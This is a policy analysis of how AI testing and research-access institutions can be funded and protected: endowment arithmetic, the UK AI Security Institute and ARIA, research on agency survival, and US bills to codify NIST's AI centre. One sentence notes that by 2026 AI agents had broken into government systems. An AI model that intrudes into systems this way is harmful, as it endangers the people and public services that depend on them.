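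### The price of a lasting endowment

The endowment an institution needs depends on its cost in the first year (C), the yearly return on the investments after fees (r) and the yearly growth in its costs (g).

If the first payment falls one year after the gift, the institution needs C/(1 + r) today to cover it. The second payment is larger because costs have grown, but the money for it has two years to earn returns, so it takes C(1 + g)/(1 + r)² today. Each later amount is the previous one multiplied by (1 + g)/(1 + r). If g is below r, the amounts shrink and their sum is C/(r − g). If g equals or exceeds r, they never shrink, and no finite endowment is large enough.

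For example, if an institution costs $20 million in its first year, its costs grow by 2 per cent a year and its endowment returns 6 per cent, it needs $500 million. That is $20 million divided by 0.04, the difference between the two rates. In the first year the fund earns $30 million and pays out $20 million. It then has $510 million, 2 per cent more, to support a budget that has also grown by 2 per cent.

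A fund that only has to last ten years can also spend its capital, so it needs C/(r − g) × [1 − ((1 + g)/(1 + r))¹⁰]. The table gives both results for a 6 per cent return. The smallest budget matches the US centre's $10 million a year, and the other two are close to levels in current proposals.

| First-year cost | Lasting endowment, costs grow 2% | Lasting endowment, costs grow 4% | Ten-year fund, costs grow 2% | Ten-year fund, costs grow 4% |
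|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $250 million | $500 million | $80 million | $87 million |
| $20 million | $500 million | $1 billion | $160 million | $173 million |
| $100 million | $2.5 billion | $5 billion | $798 million | $867 million |

If an institution's costs grow by 4 per cent a year instead of 2, a permanent endowment must be twice as large, but a ten-year fund only about 9 per cent larger. A legislature unsure about future costs therefore takes a much smaller risk with a ten-year fund, and pays far less at the start. But the institution's opponents can end it by waiting for the money to run out, as happened to the Millennium foundation.

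A 6 per cent return is plausible but not guaranteed. The Nesta Trust earned about 7 per cent, including income and gains, in the year to March 2025, and the *Annual Report and Accounts 2025* of the Esmée Fairbairn Foundation, another British charity, gives a return of 9.4 per cent. But figures in the Charity Commission's *The Nesta Trust* imply that the trust lost about 3 per cent in the year to March 2023. On the table's more favourable assumptions, spending £36 million a year for ever would require an endowment of about £900 million, more than twice what the trust has.

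### Computing costs

Salaries and rent usually grow at a fairly predictable rate. Computing costs are much harder to forecast, because they depend on both the price of computing and the amount an institution needs.

Suppose the price of a given amount of computing falls by 30 per cent a year. If a thorough evaluation of a new model needs 40 per cent more computing each year, its cost falls by 2 per cent a year. If the computing needed doubles each year, the cost rises by 40 per cent a year, and no endowment can keep up. Computing prices can also rise for a while when chips or electricity are scarce, so the 30 per cent fall is not a safe assumption.

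Testing in 2026 suggests that computing needs will grow quickly. An AI agent has to query the model many times to get through a task like the 32-step simulated attack in the Kimi K3 assessment, and testers have to repeat the task because results vary. The US centre also has more models to test, since its agreements grew from two developers to five in under two years.

A broker can control its costs more easily than a testing body can, because it can limit the number of projects it accepts. The NAIRR pilot supported about 600 research teams in its first two years and had reached about 800 projects some eight months later, adding roughly 25 a month. A testing body that runs only half the tests a new model needs may miss a dangerous capability.

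Even a small computing budget can become a problem if it grows faster than the endowment's return. If computing makes up $2 million of a $20 million budget and grows by 40 per cent a year, it will cost $58 million in the eleventh year. In practice, the trustees would cap computing spending and the institution would test fewer models.

Endowing only the predictable costs would be more sensible. With the same split as in the mandatory funding example, an endowment of $200 million would cover the $8 million a year of running costs, if these grew by 2 per cent a year. A ten-year fund could cover the other $12 million a year, for new computing. That fund would need $96 million if computing costs grew by 2 per cent a year, but $535 million if they grew by 40 per cent. Given that range, a legislature might prefer to fund computing for three or four years at a time and revise the amount as prices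 change.

### Computing and model credits

Companies could donate computing time or credits for using their models, as NAIRR's private partners already do. These donations cost a developer less than the list price, especially when it has spare capacity. If donors reliably covered $5 million of a $20 million budget every year, the permanent endowment could be $125 million smaller if costs grew by 2 per cent a year, or $250 million smaller if they grew by 4 per cent.

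But few companies will commit to permanent support. A company can decline to renew its credits after a critical report, and credits cannot pay salaries. Credits also tend to work only on the donor's own systems, so an institution that relied on them would study the most generous companies more closely than the others.

A pledge of $5 million in credits covers fewer evaluations each year if evaluations become more expensive. If a developer instead promised enough use of each new model to complete an agreed set of tests, the developer would bear the risk of rising costs. Institutions should ask for this second kind of promise and use their own money for anything they can't do without.

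### What an endowment leaves exposed

Congress can tax an endowment's returns. In 2025 the One Big Beautiful Bill Act raised the tax on the investment income of the richest private universities from 1.4 per cent to as much as 8 per cent. That tax does not cover research institutes in general, but a similar one could. An 8 per cent tax would reduce a 6 per cent return to 5.52 per cent. If costs grew by 2 per cent a year, the $20 million institution would then need an endowment of $568 million instead of $500 million. At 4 per cent growth, it would need $1.32 billion instead of $1 billion.

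The terms of the gift can also restrict the institution. Nesta's trust must keep at least £260 million, so a 38 per cent fall in its investments would leave it unable to spend any capital. Donors can also add conditions when they give more money. When the Canadian government gave more to the Canada Foundation for Innovation, it amended the funding agreement to reflect changes in government policy.

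Investment losses do the most harm in an endowment's early years. If a $500 million fund lost 20 per cent in its first year and still paid out $20 million, or 4 per cent of its original value, it would have $380 million left. At the same rate it could safely spend $15.2 million in the second year, about a quarter less than it had planned. An AI institution should avoid holding many shares in technology companies. Otherwise a slump in the AI industry could shrink its endowment and its donors' fortunes at the same time, and critics could say that it profits from the companies it studies.

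Private donors could supply the capital if a legislature won't, but they often pay in instalments and may stop. The wealthiest people interested in AI often made their money from AI companies. An institution could protect itself by taking the whole gift upfront, giving donors no role in choosing trustees, and limiting any one donor's share.

An endowment cannot make a developer cooperate. An institution with $5 billion could study open models in depth and buy ordinary access to closed ones, but it would still need the developer's consent to examine a closed model's internals or test it before release. Paying for secure rooms, vetted staff and the time of the developer's engineers would help with some of the developer's objections. Nesta and the Canadian foundations had an easier task, since they were offering money to people who had applied for it. The leading AI developers do not need a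 research institute's money and can refuse access.

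## The UK AI Security Institute and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency

The UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models, is part of a government department and has no statute of its own. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds risky scientific projects, has its own act of Parliament, and ministers cannot use that act to dissolve it before 2032. One of ARIA's programmes supports research on proving that AI systems are safe, but ARIA is not an access institution. Its statute could still be a model for a British access institution.

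### The institute under three prime ministers

The institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026) dates to April 2023. The government promised it an initial £100 million. On 2 November 2023, during the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety, Rishi Sunak's Conservative government turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* said this put it on "a permanent footing", but no law made it permanent. The institute was a unit of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), and ministers can merge or close such a unit by administrative decision.

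Labour won the July 2024 election and kept the institute. On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. According to the announcement, which appears in ADS Group's *UK AI Security Institute established*, the new name reflected a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. In UK Parliament's *Letter AI Security Institute*, a minister also mentioned a new criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, and wrote that he had "instructed the Institute to take a leading role" in testing models from any country.

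This was a milder change than the American one four months later, because the institute had tested models for dangerous abilities from the start and kept doing so. But some critics disliked the direction. *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) pointed to the institute's partnership with the Defence Ministry's laboratory and warned that using frontier AI in defence carries security risks of its own.

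Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as Labour prime minister on 20 July 2026 and announced the abolition of DSIT the next day. According to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), the AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, along with responsibility for AI strategy. Science went to an enlarged business department. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) contrasts Burnham's priorities, such as living costs and social care, with Starmer's hope that AI would help the economy grow. The institute therefore survived the change to a prime minister with less obvious interest in AI and moved closer to the centre of government.

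Reorganisations like this are expensive even when no budgets are cut. Huxiu's *英国首相伯纳姆解散科技部 DSIT职能一分为三引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of DSIT's abolition, cites research by the Institute for Government, a think tank, that puts the initial cost of a new department at about £15 million and the cost of lost productivity far higher. An earlier merger took two years to settle down. The AI Security Institute may have been disrupted less than most of DSIT, since it moved as a whole.

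### The promised statute

In November 2024 Kyle told a *Financial Times* conference that legislation would make developers' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers would sponsor but not run. By November 2026 the government had done neither. That month the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) noted that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI, and listed the lack of statutory powers over model access as one of ten gaps. The committee has MPs from three parties and a Labour majority.

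The current government has promised less than Kyle did. In October 2026 the AI minister said in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) that the government would "legislate wherever necessary". The measures it announced that day dealt with cyber defence, incidents involving AI agents and the reporting of near misses, but did not include a statute for the institute.

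The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation is a discouraging precedent. The government set up the centre inside a department in 2018 and said it would seek a statutory footing for it, but never passed the law. In 2024 the government renamed the centre and narrowed its role.

Kyle promised to make the institute independent of ministers and give it a legal right to examine models. Independence would make the institute harder to close or redirect. The legal right would protect its work if developers lost interest in cooperating, but a minister could still decide when to use that right if the institute stayed inside a department.

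### Access to models

The institute relies on developers' consent, which they have often given. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release.

In September 2026 the White House interrupted this access by asking OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until US agencies had tested them, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026), which cited *Politico*. An American official said the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners. Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model. The administration then reversed its position, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days.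 On 12 October the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) said the institute was testing the latest generation of models after work with developers and the US government.

A statute that protected the institute only from British ministers would have made no difference. A power to demand models might have helped, but the committee notes that most leading developers are headquartered in the United States or China, outside Britain's jurisdiction. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. If the British and American governments made conflicting demands, a company would probably delay its British launch rather than defy Washington, so this requirement would be more useful against a developer that chose not to cooperate.

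The institute is mainly a testing body and does only a little to broker resources for outside researchers. They do not share the institute's access, but they get its published findings, some funding and its free testing software, Inspect, which Cavanaugh and Camilleri say several other national institutes use. In July 2025 the institute also launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund that offers researchers grants and computing credits. The project's partners include ARIA, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business.

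Cavanaugh and Camilleri advise the AI Security Institute not to become a research funder, because its technical staff are its most important asset and are already busy. This is sensible for a testing body, but university researchers would still have to negotiate with developers on their own.

### What a spending review guarantees

The institute's budget is small by government standards. The comparisons with the American centre imply about £60–70 million a year, roughly half of one per cent of the £13.9 billion that Huxiu reports DSIT had for research in 2025–26. Huxiu also reports that DSIT secured £86 billion for all public research between 2026 and 2030 before it was abolished.

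That £86 billion comes from a spending review, in which the Treasury sets each department's spending limits for several years. This helps research bodies because a department that knows its limit for 2029 can sign a four-year grant or hire specialists on longer contracts, and a chancellor who cuts the limit early has to break a published promise.

But a spending review is a plan, unlike an American multi-year appropriation, which is a law. The British Parliament still approves spending every year, and it votes on large totals for each department. Ministers decide how much of a total a small body gets, so the Cabinet Office could halve the institute's budget to pay for something else and stay within its own settlement.

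A new government can also hold a new review. The research settlement runs until March 2030, but Britain must have an election by August 2029. Control of the money can become unclear even without an election. A week after DSIT's abolition, universities complained that the government had not yet said which department would oversee tens of billions of pounds of research funding.

Announcements made outside a spending settlement offer even less protection. In August 2024 the new Labour government, which spared the testing institute, shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects announced by the Conservatives, saying its predecessor had never set the money aside. They included £800 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh and £500 million for the AI Research Resource, a broker that gives researchers computing time and is Britain's nearest equivalent to NAIRR. Labour revived the Edinburgh project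 the following year with up to £750 million.

### What the ARIA Act protects

Ministers designed ARIA as an independent funder that would tolerate failure. The *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* makes it a corporation separate from the Crown, with its own property. Ministers may not dissolve it by regulations until ten years after the act passed on 24 February 2022, and even then they must consult ARIA and get the approval of both Houses of Parliament.

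The act protects ARIA for ten years but makes it easier to close after that. If the act had said nothing about dissolution, ministers would normally need a new act to close ARIA at any date. From 2032 they will need only a vote on regulations in each House, which takes far less parliamentary time.

ARIA's board rules protect its executive members much better than its other members. The minister appoints the chair and most of the non-executive members, and non-executives must form a majority of the board. The chair appoints the executives, and the minister can veto an appointment or remove an executive only on grounds of national security. The chief executive serves a fixed term of up to five years and can be appointed no more than twice. But the minister can dismiss the chair and the non-executives for absence, for unfitness or on "such other grounds as the Secretary of State considers appropriate",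 which allows a dismissal over policy. A minister who wanted a different chief executive could replace the chair and wait for the term to end, or hope that the new board would act sooner.

A minister could not easily stop ARIA from operating by removing board members, because half the members make a quorum and vacancies do not invalidate its decisions.

ARIA's statute lets ministers give it orders only for national security. A similar statute might still have allowed the instruction that a minister gave the AI Security Institute in 2025, because he justified it on security grounds.

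The act does not protect ARIA's income. Under it, the minister "may" make grants to ARIA, attach conditions and require repayment. The government promised ARIA £800 million and reaffirmed the figure in the spending reviews of 2020 and 2021, according to the Department for Business, Energy and Industrial Strategy's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022 Explanatory Notes* (2022). The money comes out of the sponsoring department's budget. In 2028, a minister could not dissolve ARIA but could lawfully cut its funding to just enough to cover basic administration.

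### The objections in Parliament

Most of the opposition to the bill concerned secrecy. ARIA does not have to answer requests under the Freedom of Information Act or follow public purchasing rules. The government argued that ARIA needed to work quickly. Labour supported the agency but said that the exemption could become "a side door to sleaze in science", according to *PARLIAMENTARY DEBATE*, a transcript of the bill committee's discussion. Labour MP Andy Slaughter, quoted by the newspaper publishers' association (NMA, 2021), noted that freedom-of-information requests had exposed scandals at DARPA, the American defence research agency on which ministers had broadly modelled ARIA.

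On 7 June 2021 MPs rejected an amendment to end the exemption by 363 votes to 264, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Bill* (2021). Critics also thought the agency's mission was too vague, but MPs rejected changes to it, according to Research Professional News' *Parliamentarians vote against proposed changes to the agency’s mission and transparency*.

ARIA is subject to outside scrutiny. Parliament's auditor examines its accounts, the Parliamentary Ombudsman can investigate it, its records are public records, and the minister must lay its annual report before Parliament.

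The critics still had the better argument on secrecy. British law already lets public bodies withhold information that would harm national security or commercial interests, which covers most of what an access institution would need to hide. A blanket exemption saves some staff time but makes it harder for the public to check for favouritism. In September 2026 ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, resigned over a role at Anthropic, and a select committee chair said that questions remained about conflicts of interest, according to *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (Times Higher Education, 2026). An AI access institution would face such conflicts more often, because AI developers want to hire the people best qualified to run it.

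In the same week, ARIA's chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, had to defend the agency's partnerships with American investors after pressure from the House of Lords, according to Times Higher Education's *Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships* (2026). These are the most visible political difficulties ARIA has had, and neither dispute was mainly about its statutory protections.

### What a majority can undo

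The government that won the 2021 vote by 99 could have passed almost any other provision about ARIA, and a later government with a similar majority could repeal all of them. The House of Lords can usually delay a bill by about a year but cannot block it for good. The Lords have more formal power over regulations, which they can reject outright but very rarely do. A government worried that the Lords would reject its regulations could introduce a bill instead.

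ARIA's act therefore mostly protects it from being closed quickly. The bill took almost twelve months to pass, and a repeal would also have to compete for parliamentary time with the government's other plans. That would give ARIA's grant holders time to lobby MPs. In his first week in office, Burnham abolished DSIT in a day and could have closed the AI Security Institute in the same announcement, but not ARIA, which got a new sponsoring department.

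| | AI Security Institute | ARIA |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Part of the Cabinet Office; no statute | Corporation under an act of 2022 |
| How a government could close it | An administrative decision | A new act, or from 2032 regulations that both Houses approve |
| How ministers can redirect it | Direct instructions | Security directions, grant conditions and new non-executive members |
| Who sets its income | Ministers | Ministers |
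| Freedom-of-information law | Applies, with the usual exceptions | Does not apply |
| Pressure so far | A change of governing party, a renaming, a change of department and a 17-day loss of access | A change of governing party, two changes of department and questions about conflicts of interest |

ARIA's survival is weak evidence that its act protects it, because no government is known to have tried to close it. The AI Security Institute has faced more challenges, but it has not faced a hostile government either.

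### Why the institute has survived

The most obvious explanation for the institute's survival is that both main parties supported it. Sunak could present it as an achievement of his summit, and Labour wanted to strengthen it. It probably also helped that other countries copied it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten other countries, so a government that closed the original would have given up Britain's lead.

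The institute's small size probably also helped it survive the 2024 change of government. Closing it would have saved only a small fraction of the £1.3 billion that Labour found by shelving computing projects. But a small unit without strong supporters is also easy to absorb into another body, as happened to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation.

The institute's security role explains its later years better than it explains Labour's initial decision to keep it. Labour had kept the institute for seven months before adding "security" to its name, although the early work on weapons and cyberattacks may already have won it support in government. By 2026 AI agents had broken into government systems, and the institute's work was clearly useful to the Home Office and the intelligence agencies, which makes its transfer to the Cabinet Office easier to understand.

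The institute also has staff whom the government would struggle to replace. Narayan said in October that it had over a hundred technical experts, many of whom could earn more in industry. A large expert staff and agreement between the parties may help an institution survive, but neither seems necessary, because the American centre has survived with far fewer staff and without such clear agreement.

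Both bodies were cheap and did work that security officials wanted, and no statute stopped ministers from changing their priorities. Two cases are too few to be sure, but being easy to redirect may have helped both survive. If so, the British institute is safest while its findings are convenient for the government. It would face a harder test if it reported serious dangers in a model from a company whose investment the government was trying to attract.

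## What studies of many public bodies show about survival

Two AI institutes are too few to show how much insulation matters, but political scientists have studied the records of hundreds of public bodies. In the United States, agencies Congress created by statute ended about half as often in any given year as those the executive created. But the researchers recorded only whether a body still existed, and a body can exist for years without doing its job.

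### Why politicians insulate public bodies

Politicians who insulate a public body give up some of their own control over it. Terry Moe, a political scientist, argued in 1989 that they accept this because they expect to lose power one day. Lewis (2004) explains in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* that interest groups value a policy less if the next government is likely to undo it, so the coalition that passes the policy writes fixed terms, party-balance rules and detailed duties into the law.

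As a senator in the 1930s, Harry Truman wanted an independent commission to regulate waterways, because transport "should be no political football". As president a decade later, he complained that transport policy was incoherent and came to support a single department that he could direct.

Rui de Figueiredo (2002), in *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty, and Policy Insulation*, modelled the choice to insulate public bodies from later governments as a repeated game and concluded that electorally weak coalitions have the most reason to insulate. Suppose a coalition gets full value from an uninsulated body while in power and none while out of power. Insulation would keep the body faithful to its original purpose forever, but rigid rules would reduce its value by 40 per cent. The coalition would then get 60 per cent of the full value every year, so it should insulate the body if it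 expects to govern 30 per cent of the time but not if it expects to govern 80 per cent of the time.

Moe argues that a coalition insulates a body because it may lose the next election, but Lewis points out that the winners could then repeal the insulation. This is partly explained by the difficulty of repealing laws in the American system. Lewis adds that Congress often doesn't want to repeal the insulation. An insulated agency changes less with each new president, so its policies should stay closer to the middle of Congress, where opinion moves more slowly. Lewis assumed this rather than showing it, because nobody had a measure of policy that worked across hundreds of agencies.

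### Two very different death rates

Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) compared the agencies inside US cabinet departments in 1923 with those in 1973. Only 27 of the earlier group, about 15 per cent, no longer existed. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) followed agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 251 of 426 had ended. This is 59 per cent, although the article gives 62 per cent.

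Much of the difference comes from how Kaufman and Lewis counted. If the government had created 100 bureaus in 1930 and closed 60 of them by 1960, Kaufman would have missed all 60 closures because he compared only two snapshots. The agencies in his first snapshot had already outlived many of their contemporaries. He also left out agencies outside the cabinet departments, which may be less durable. Lewis's figure is the better guide for a new institution because he followed agencies from their creation.

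### How a hazard model works

Researchers use a hazard model to study why some bodies last longer than others, since neither percentage explains this. The hazard rate is the chance that a body still open at the start of a year will end during that year. If 6 of 100 bodies end in their first year and 6 of the remaining 94 in their second, the hazard rises from 6 per cent to 6.4 per cent.

Hazard models can also include bodies that outlive the study. If an agency was created in 1990 and was still open when the study ended at the end of 1997, the model counts the seven years it is known to have survived and assumes no end date. Leaving such agencies out would make agencies look shorter-lived than they are.

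The model then estimates how much each feature multiplies the hazard. A hazard ratio of 0.5 means that bodies with the feature face half the yearly risk of those without it. At a hazard of 6 per cent a year, 54 per cent of bodies survive ten years, compared with 74 per cent at half that hazard.

### Insulated agencies in the United States

Lewis's 2004 article used a closely related model that directly estimates how long an agency lasts. It covered 423 agencies, 250 of which had ended by the close of 1997, and compared agencies with and without several kinds of insulation.

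| Feature | Agencies with it | Estimated chance of surviving fifty years |
|---|---|---|
| Creation by statute | About 180 | 20 to 30 percentage points higher than for agencies that the executive created |
| Exemption from the normal White House budget review | 39 | About 60 per cent, against 20 per cent |
| Party-balance rule for appointments | 23 | More than twice as high as without the rule |
| Fixed terms for leaders | 59 | About 35 per cent, against 25 per cent |

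The result for fixed terms is the weakest and could easily be due to chance. Boards and commissions also did not last as long as agencies with a single head, which were about three times as likely to reach fifty years. Lewis's estimates imply that a board with fixed terms but no party-balance rule would be expected to last about a quarter less time than a single-headed agency with neither feature. The margin of error is wide, but the estimates give no sign that a fixed-term board by itself helps an institution last.

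The large apparent benefit of exemption from budget review may be overstated, because Lewis could not tell which agencies had the exemption from the start and which gained it later. Agencies that survived longer had more time to gain one, which may explain some of the link between exemption and survival.

An agency insulated from the president is still exposed to Congress. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science and technology, belonged to the legislative branch and did not need White House approval for its budget. A new Republican majority closed it in 1995. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, report that Republican leaders presented the closure as a saving, but that many members resented the office's expansion into subjects such as health care. An AI institute that moved to the legislative branch for protection from the president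 would face the same danger.

### Party turnover, age and budgets

Lewis's 2002 article tested whether agencies are more likely to be terminated when their opponents take power. The yearly risk of termination was about 67 per cent higher when the president came from a different party than the one in office at the agency's creation. It was about twice as high when one party controlled both the White House and Congress. A change from full control by one party to full control by the other more than tripled the risk.

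In *After Enactment* (2010), Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell found a similar pattern among federal domestic programmes created between 1971 and 2003. Changes in the party make-up of Congress after enactment strongly affected how long programmes lasted and how much money they received. The National AI Research Resource is also a programme rather than an agency, so this study is closer to its position.

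Carpenter and Lewis expected an agency's risk of being closed to start low, rise and then fall. They reasoned that politicians learn about an agency mainly from its rare, visible failures, and wait for more evidence before closing it because closure is expensive and hard to reverse. An older theory held that public bodies are most at risk just after their creation and become safer every year as they gain allies. Carpenter and Lewis tested that theory on 398 agencies from the same data, leaving out the temporary ones.

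The data broadly fit this prediction, though the timing of the peak in risk is uncertain. It comes about five years after creation in the simplest estimate, but at twelve years in the article's conclusion. If the pattern still holds, the AI bodies founded in 2023 and 2024 have not yet reached the years of highest risk, so their survival so far is only weak evidence that they are secure.

Carpenter and Lewis also found that agencies were less likely to close when the federal deficit was large. Their estimates imply that a $100 billion improvement in the budget balance, in 1995 dollars, raised an agency's yearly risk of closure by roughly half. They think this is because closing an agency costs money at first, for severance pay, moving staff and compensating its supporters. Another possible reason is that a government with a surplus may merge small agencies into expensive new ones. When Carpenter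 and Lewis controlled for the number of new agencies, the effect shrank, and in one of their three models it was no longer statistically significant. Even if the finding is right, a government with a large deficit can still cut an agency's budget without closing it.

### British public bodies

If party turnover endangers public bodies in the United States, it should endanger them more in Britain, where a new majority can usually pass the laws it wants. Greasley and Hanretty tested this in *Credibility and agency termination under parliamentarism*, which covers 723 British arm's-length bodies between 1985 and 2008 and records 420 terminations.

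The researchers found that the distance between the policies of the current government and those of the government that created a body made no measurable difference to the body's chance of survival. Their estimate is precise enough to rule out an effect as large as they expected. However, the governing party changed only once in those 23 years, in 1997. The researchers got more variation by measuring policy distance from each year's budget speech, but shifts within one party are weak evidence of what happens when a hostile party takes office.

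Greasley and Hanretty suggest several reasons for the result. British governments may not design bodies to serve their own party. Each party may leave alone the bodies the other created because it expects to lose power again. Or bodies may adapt enough to a new government that it has no need to close them. The last explanation fits the AI Security Institute, which has followed ministers' changing priorities.

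A body's purpose and legal form made more difference. Regulators had about half the yearly risk of bodies that represented consumers or other groups, with a plausible range from a third to three-quarters. Bodies that supplied expertise had about three-quarters of the risk of those representative bodies, but this difference could be due to chance. Executive bodies, which usually have their own staff and budgets, had about half the risk of purely advisory ones. The results for purpose are somewhat uncertain because the two researchers classified each body by hand and at first agreed on only 76 per cent of them.

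The link with public finances also differed from the American one. Higher government debt was associated with a higher risk of closure for British bodies in their third to seventh years, but a lower risk for younger and older ones. A British access institution in its fifth year should not assume that the cost of closing it will protect it.

### Whether insulation is the cause

A body with powerful supporters is more likely to get a statute and also more likely to survive, so survival that seems to result from the statute may be due to the supporters instead.

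Suppose there are 100 popular bodies, 80 of them with statutes, and 100 unpopular ones, 20 of them with statutes. Popular bodies have a 70 per cent chance of surviving and unpopular ones a 30 per cent chance, whether or not they have a statute. Then 62 per cent of the bodies with statutes would survive, compared with 38 per cent of those without. This gap of 24 percentage points is about as large as the one Lewis found, even though the statutes in this example had no effect.

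Lewis tried to address this problem by comparing agencies of similar size and function that Congress or the president had created under similar political conditions, and the results held up. But Lewis acknowledged that the ideal control would be a measure of how much support an agency had from the groups it served, and there was no such measure.

The studies could also understate the benefit of insulation. If Moe and de Figueiredo are right, politicians insulate the bodies they expect opponents to attack, and weak coalitions do so most. Insulated bodies would then have more opponents and weaker supporters than average. Both biases probably exist, and these studies don't show which is stronger. The benefit of a statute is the easiest to believe, because a statute prevents the executive alone from closing a body.

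### What counts as the end of a body

Lewis used the US government's official list of terminated agencies but left out those that had only changed their names or moved intact to another department. If some of an agency's functions continued, Lewis counted it as terminated only if its name, location and functions had all changed. By that rule, the US AI Safety Institute would count as having survived in 2025, because it stayed inside NIST.

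Greasley and Hanretty counted mergers and replacements as terminations, reasoning that a body's reputation belongs to a particular organisation with a particular record. For example, they counted the Apple and Pear Research Council as terminated in 2003, although another public body took over its work. They would have more reason to count the AI Safety Institute as terminated than they had with the council.

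Neither rule captures a body that keeps its name but loses part of its job. In 2010 a new British government considered abolishing the Food Standards Agency. It kept the agency but took away its responsibility for food labelling and for checking that food is what it is sold as. When horse meat turned up in ready meals a few years later, Parliament's auditors linked the scandal to those changes.

A count of terminated agencies can also overstate how much was lost. Congress abolished the National Biological Service in the mid-1990s, and Lewis counts it as terminated, but most of its staff and functions moved to the US Geological Survey. A researcher who depended on its data might have lost very little.

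Carpenter and Lewis also did not count an agency as terminated if politicians deprived it of money instead of abolishing it. They considered this rare, and often a step towards formal closure. That choice looks more serious after recent events in the United States. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau nearly ran out of money and the US Institute of Peace lost its staff, but a study using these rules would count both as surviving.

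The samples also leave out many of the bodies most like an access institution. Lewis excluded research institutions, and excluded the Institute of Peace by name. Greasley and Hanretty studied only bodies at arm's length from ministers, so a unit inside a department, such as the AI Security Institute, would not qualify.

### Using the old data after Trump v. Slaughter

The American data on agencies end in 1997, almost three decades before the Supreme Court's decision on for-cause protection. None of these studies measured that protection separately, so they cannot show how much its loss matters. Lewis's result for fixed terms may include some of the protection's effect, since many officials with fixed terms also had it. That result was already weak, which suggests that a fixed term will now do even less to help an agency survive.

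*Responding to the Erosion of Independent Regulation*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, correctly argues that protection from removal is only one part of an agency's independence. But some of the other parts depend on it, including party-balance rules, as Justice Sotomayor warned in her dissent. An agency head whom the president can fire may not dare to send a budget request straight to Congress if the president objects, even when the law allows it. Presidents have also become more willing to supervise independent agencies. Democracy Journal's *A Test of Executive Power* describes Trump's order requiring independent regulators to submit their draft rules to the White House budget office.

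The findings on statutes and party turnover should hold up better, because the ruling did not change what it takes to repeal a statute. Lewis's fifty-year survival rates are less reliable and should not serve as a forecast for an institution founded now, because they describe a period when presidents seldom tested how far they could cut an agency without closing it.

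## Proposals to protect US AI access institutions

In June 2026 the House science committee approved two bills that would write the AI centre at NIST and the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) into law. No member voted against either bill. The bills would stop a president from closing either institution without Congress, the protection best supported by studies of other agencies, but would do much less to protect the institutions' funding and leaders. Neither bill had become law by early December.

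### The bill for the AI centre

In 2024, Jay Obernolte, a Republican representative from California, sponsored a House bill to establish the AI Safety Institute in law. The bill failed, and he told a hearing in February 2025 that he would try again, according to Baksh (2025), in *Rep. Obernolte plans to reintroduce bill codifying AI Safety Institute at NIST*. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House Science Committee approved his new bill unanimously.

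The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would require the commerce secretary to set up a Center for AI Security and Innovation inside NIST, renaming the existing centre. The director would have to evaluate American and foreign frontier systems, help NIST write voluntary standards, and arrange testing agreements with developers, which would remain voluntary. The centre already does most of this, but under the act a secretary could no longer cancel it by memo.

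The director would have a lot of discretion, including over which systems count as "frontier". A very demanding definition could exclude most American models. Under a clause headed "Optional publication", the director "may" publish evaluations. That would settle the dispute over the centre's halted reports in the administration's favour, because withholding a report would plainly be lawful. At least the director would make that choice, not White House staff. But the commerce secretary would appoint the director, and the bill sets no term and no limits on dismissal.

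Other clauses better address the events of 2026. That spring, officials told the centre to stay out of interagency meetings. The bill would entitle the centre's director to take part in any White House process on AI policy and to send assessments straight to the National Security Council. It would also bar any government body from using a developer's confidential information to regulate that developer. This should reassure companies that fear Federal Trade Commission investigations, although a court might not count an investigation as regulation. The centre would need a developer's consent to publish anything the developer had supplied, which could let companies block parts of a report.

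Outside researchers would gain little from the bill. It does not restore the testing environments that the department dropped from the centre's duties in 2025, and only organisations with "a demonstrated ability" to develop or evaluate frontier systems could sign agreements. A specialist tester such as Apollo Research might qualify, but most university groups probably would not. A Senate bill is closer to the original plan because it combines a NIST centre with a programme of shared testbeds, according to Congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026).

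The House bill authorizes $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, twice what Congress allowed for fiscal 2026. Obernolte called his own figure "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right amount. He also withdrew an amendment to remove the bill's 15-person cap on technical experts the centre could hire outside normal federal pay rules. The committee's chair, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure but did not want to "undermine future progress on the bill".

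The cap on experts probably matters more than the authorization, because it would apply however much Congress appropriated.

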